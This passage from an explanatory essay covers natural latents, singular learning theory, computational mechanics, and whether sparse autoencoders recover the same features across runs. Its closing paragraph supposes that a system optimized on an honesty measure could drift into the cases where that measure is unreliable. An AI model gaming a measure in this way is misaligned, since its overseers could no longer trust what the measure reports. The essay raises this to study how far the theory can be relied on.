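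In 2026 Lorell obtained a new proof with help from AI models and checked it in Lean. Another researcher had independently written the same conjecture in Lean, and the proof also worked for that version, which makes a mistake in the formal statement less likely. But the proof allows the errors to grow by a factor of 1,771. Others soon reduced this factor to 96, and tests suggest the true one is about 2.

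The size of the factor determines whether the theorem is useful. If a loose latent has total errors of 0.01 bits, a factor of 2 guarantees a strict latent with errors of at most 0.02 bits. A factor of 96 allows almost 1 bit, and a factor of 1,771 allows almost 18 bits. Even a variable that never changes would meet the 18-bit limit for Carol's coin, because the two batches share only 3.9 bits.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses a similar question but allows many latents at once, each attached to a different set of observations. If points fall into clusters, and the clusters fall into groups, one latent could describe the centre of each cluster and another the centre of each group. Researchers have shown that the uniqueness theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. This is some evidence of convergence, but weak evidence of multiple discovery,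 because Eisenstat's paper discusses natural latents.

### Tools borrowed from other fields

Natural latents use ordinary probability and Shannon's entropy, but other researchers have used newer mathematics. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its error is *a*² + *b*². The settings with an error below some small limit form a disc, and making the limit 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller. If the error is just *a*², the settings form a strip, and the same change makes its area only 10 times smaller. The learning coefficient, which measures how fast the area shrinks, is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip.

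With *n* examples, a Bayesian learner in effect prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of

*n* × average error + learning coefficient × ln *n*.

With 1,000 examples, a coefficient of 1/2 instead of 1 saves about 3.5, which makes up for an average error up to 0.0035 higher. With a million examples, it makes up for only about 0.000007. The theory therefore predicts that a learner may switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate one as it sees more data. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about three million parameters, and used it to divide training into five stages. In an early stage the model learned which words tend to follow each other, and in a later one it learned to continue sequences that had appeared earlier in the same text. The coefficient helped to show when the model changed,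 but the researchers needed other methods to find out what it had learned.

Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and others developed, is the study of how much a system must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Suppose a source prints 0s and 1s, always printing 0 after a 1 and printing either digit with equal probability after a 0. There are 144 possible histories of ten digits, but only the last digit matters for prediction, so the histories fall into two classes, called causal states. Some alignment researchers regard natural latents as a generalization of causal states.

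For other sources, the best predictor has to keep track of how likely each hidden state is. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small language-model-style network on a source with three hidden states. Each set of probabilities for the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this source the points form a fractal. Using only a linear map, they found the same fractal in the network's activations. This is strong evidence that a network can represent the probabilities that, in theory, it needs for prediction. But they knew which pattern to look for because they had designed the source, and nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text.

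### When a list of features is unique

Identifiability theory studies when data uniquely determine a model's hidden parts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) applies it to the common assumption that a network's activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. For a text about a tennis final in England, the features for tennis, championships and England might be present, while thousands of others have strength zero. The full list of directions is called a dictionary.

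Suppose a dictionary describes every text exactly, using at most *K* features per text. Suppose also that different small combinations of its directions never give the same activations, and that the texts cover every combination of *K* features in sufficiently varied strengths. Peng and colleagues proved that any other dictionary of the same size that describes every text exactly within the same limit is then identical, apart from the order of its entries. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2*K* features for some text.

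They explain the idea with a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree by itself, this person would have to combine "sidewalktree" with another word, such as "nosidewalk". The vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the description would be longer.

Real texts can't cover every combination of features, since a text about jazz is also about music. Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for simple families of one broad feature and two narrower ones. The directions in these families are no longer strictly unique, but a large enough dictionary should still recover which texts each feature applies to.

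In practice, researchers look for features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a few dictionary entries at a time. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that small dictionaries recover the most common features and that larger ones keep them. They tested this on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for a standard statistical method.

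Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so these matches are far better than chance. But two directions counted as a match even if they were about 45 degrees apart, so the results support the prediction without showing that the matching features are the same. The theorem also does not show that a unique dictionary exists in a real network. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could take the theorem's strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption behind it.

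### Do networks learn the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell cite 2024 work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. They also mention that people can successfully merge different networks, which would be surprising if the networks organized information in unrelated ways.

Sparse autoencoders seem to give the opposite result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several on the same network and data, changing only their random starting values. In one case, only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features extracted from Llama 3 8B were shared across runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the extracted features are a useful way to break activations down, but not a list of what the network truly uses.

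This is compatible with Huh's evidence, because Paulo and Belrose compared several descriptions of one network, while Huh compared different networks as wholes. *PhysSAE* (2026) makes both kinds of comparison for small networks that solve equations from physics. Extraction runs on the same network found quite different features, with an average similarity of about 0.35, where 1 would mean identical directions. But when the networks were retrained, the causally important activity stayed about as concentrated as before.

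Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the disagreement in more detail by training 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. They found that 52.2% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 9.8% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

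Different runs placed the unstable features in roughly the same region of the space, so these features were not just noise. Their directions within that region differed between runs, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature learned from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

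The amount of agreement also depends on the extraction method. An older kind of sparse autoencoder left only 0.3% of features unstable but captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main method, so more stable features are not automatically better. Agreement is still informative, because it almost disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with an untrained network of the same design. Automatic descriptions of the untrained network's features could still look convincing.

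### What approximate uniqueness is worth

Identifiability theory fits the problem best of the three imported tools, because it concerns whether the features exist independently of the person looking for them. Singular learning theory is mainly about when a network changes, and computational mechanics works best when researchers already know the source of the data. Either could still prove essential, as abstract measure theory did for probability well after it became available. So far, though, neither has given researchers a general definition of a concept that they could not have stated without it.

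Even when a network breaks the conditions of a uniqueness theorem, the theorem can help explain why different runs find different features. Gerasimov's 20 artificial features lie in a plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent, so they violate Peng's condition that small combinations must be distinguishable. Different runs also failed to agree on these features. In such a region, researchers could treat the whole plane as the unit instead of looking for the correct directions.

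Alignment plans need more than this, because the approximate theorems limit only average errors. Carol's average uncertainty is just 0.058 bits, but it is concentrated in the roughly 6% of cases where the coin is nearly fair and the second batch is weak evidence of which side won the first. A system optimized to score well on a measure of honesty could end up in the cases where the measure is unreliable. Wentworth's defence of approximation required errors to be small everywhere, and none of these results shows that they are for a concept in a real network.
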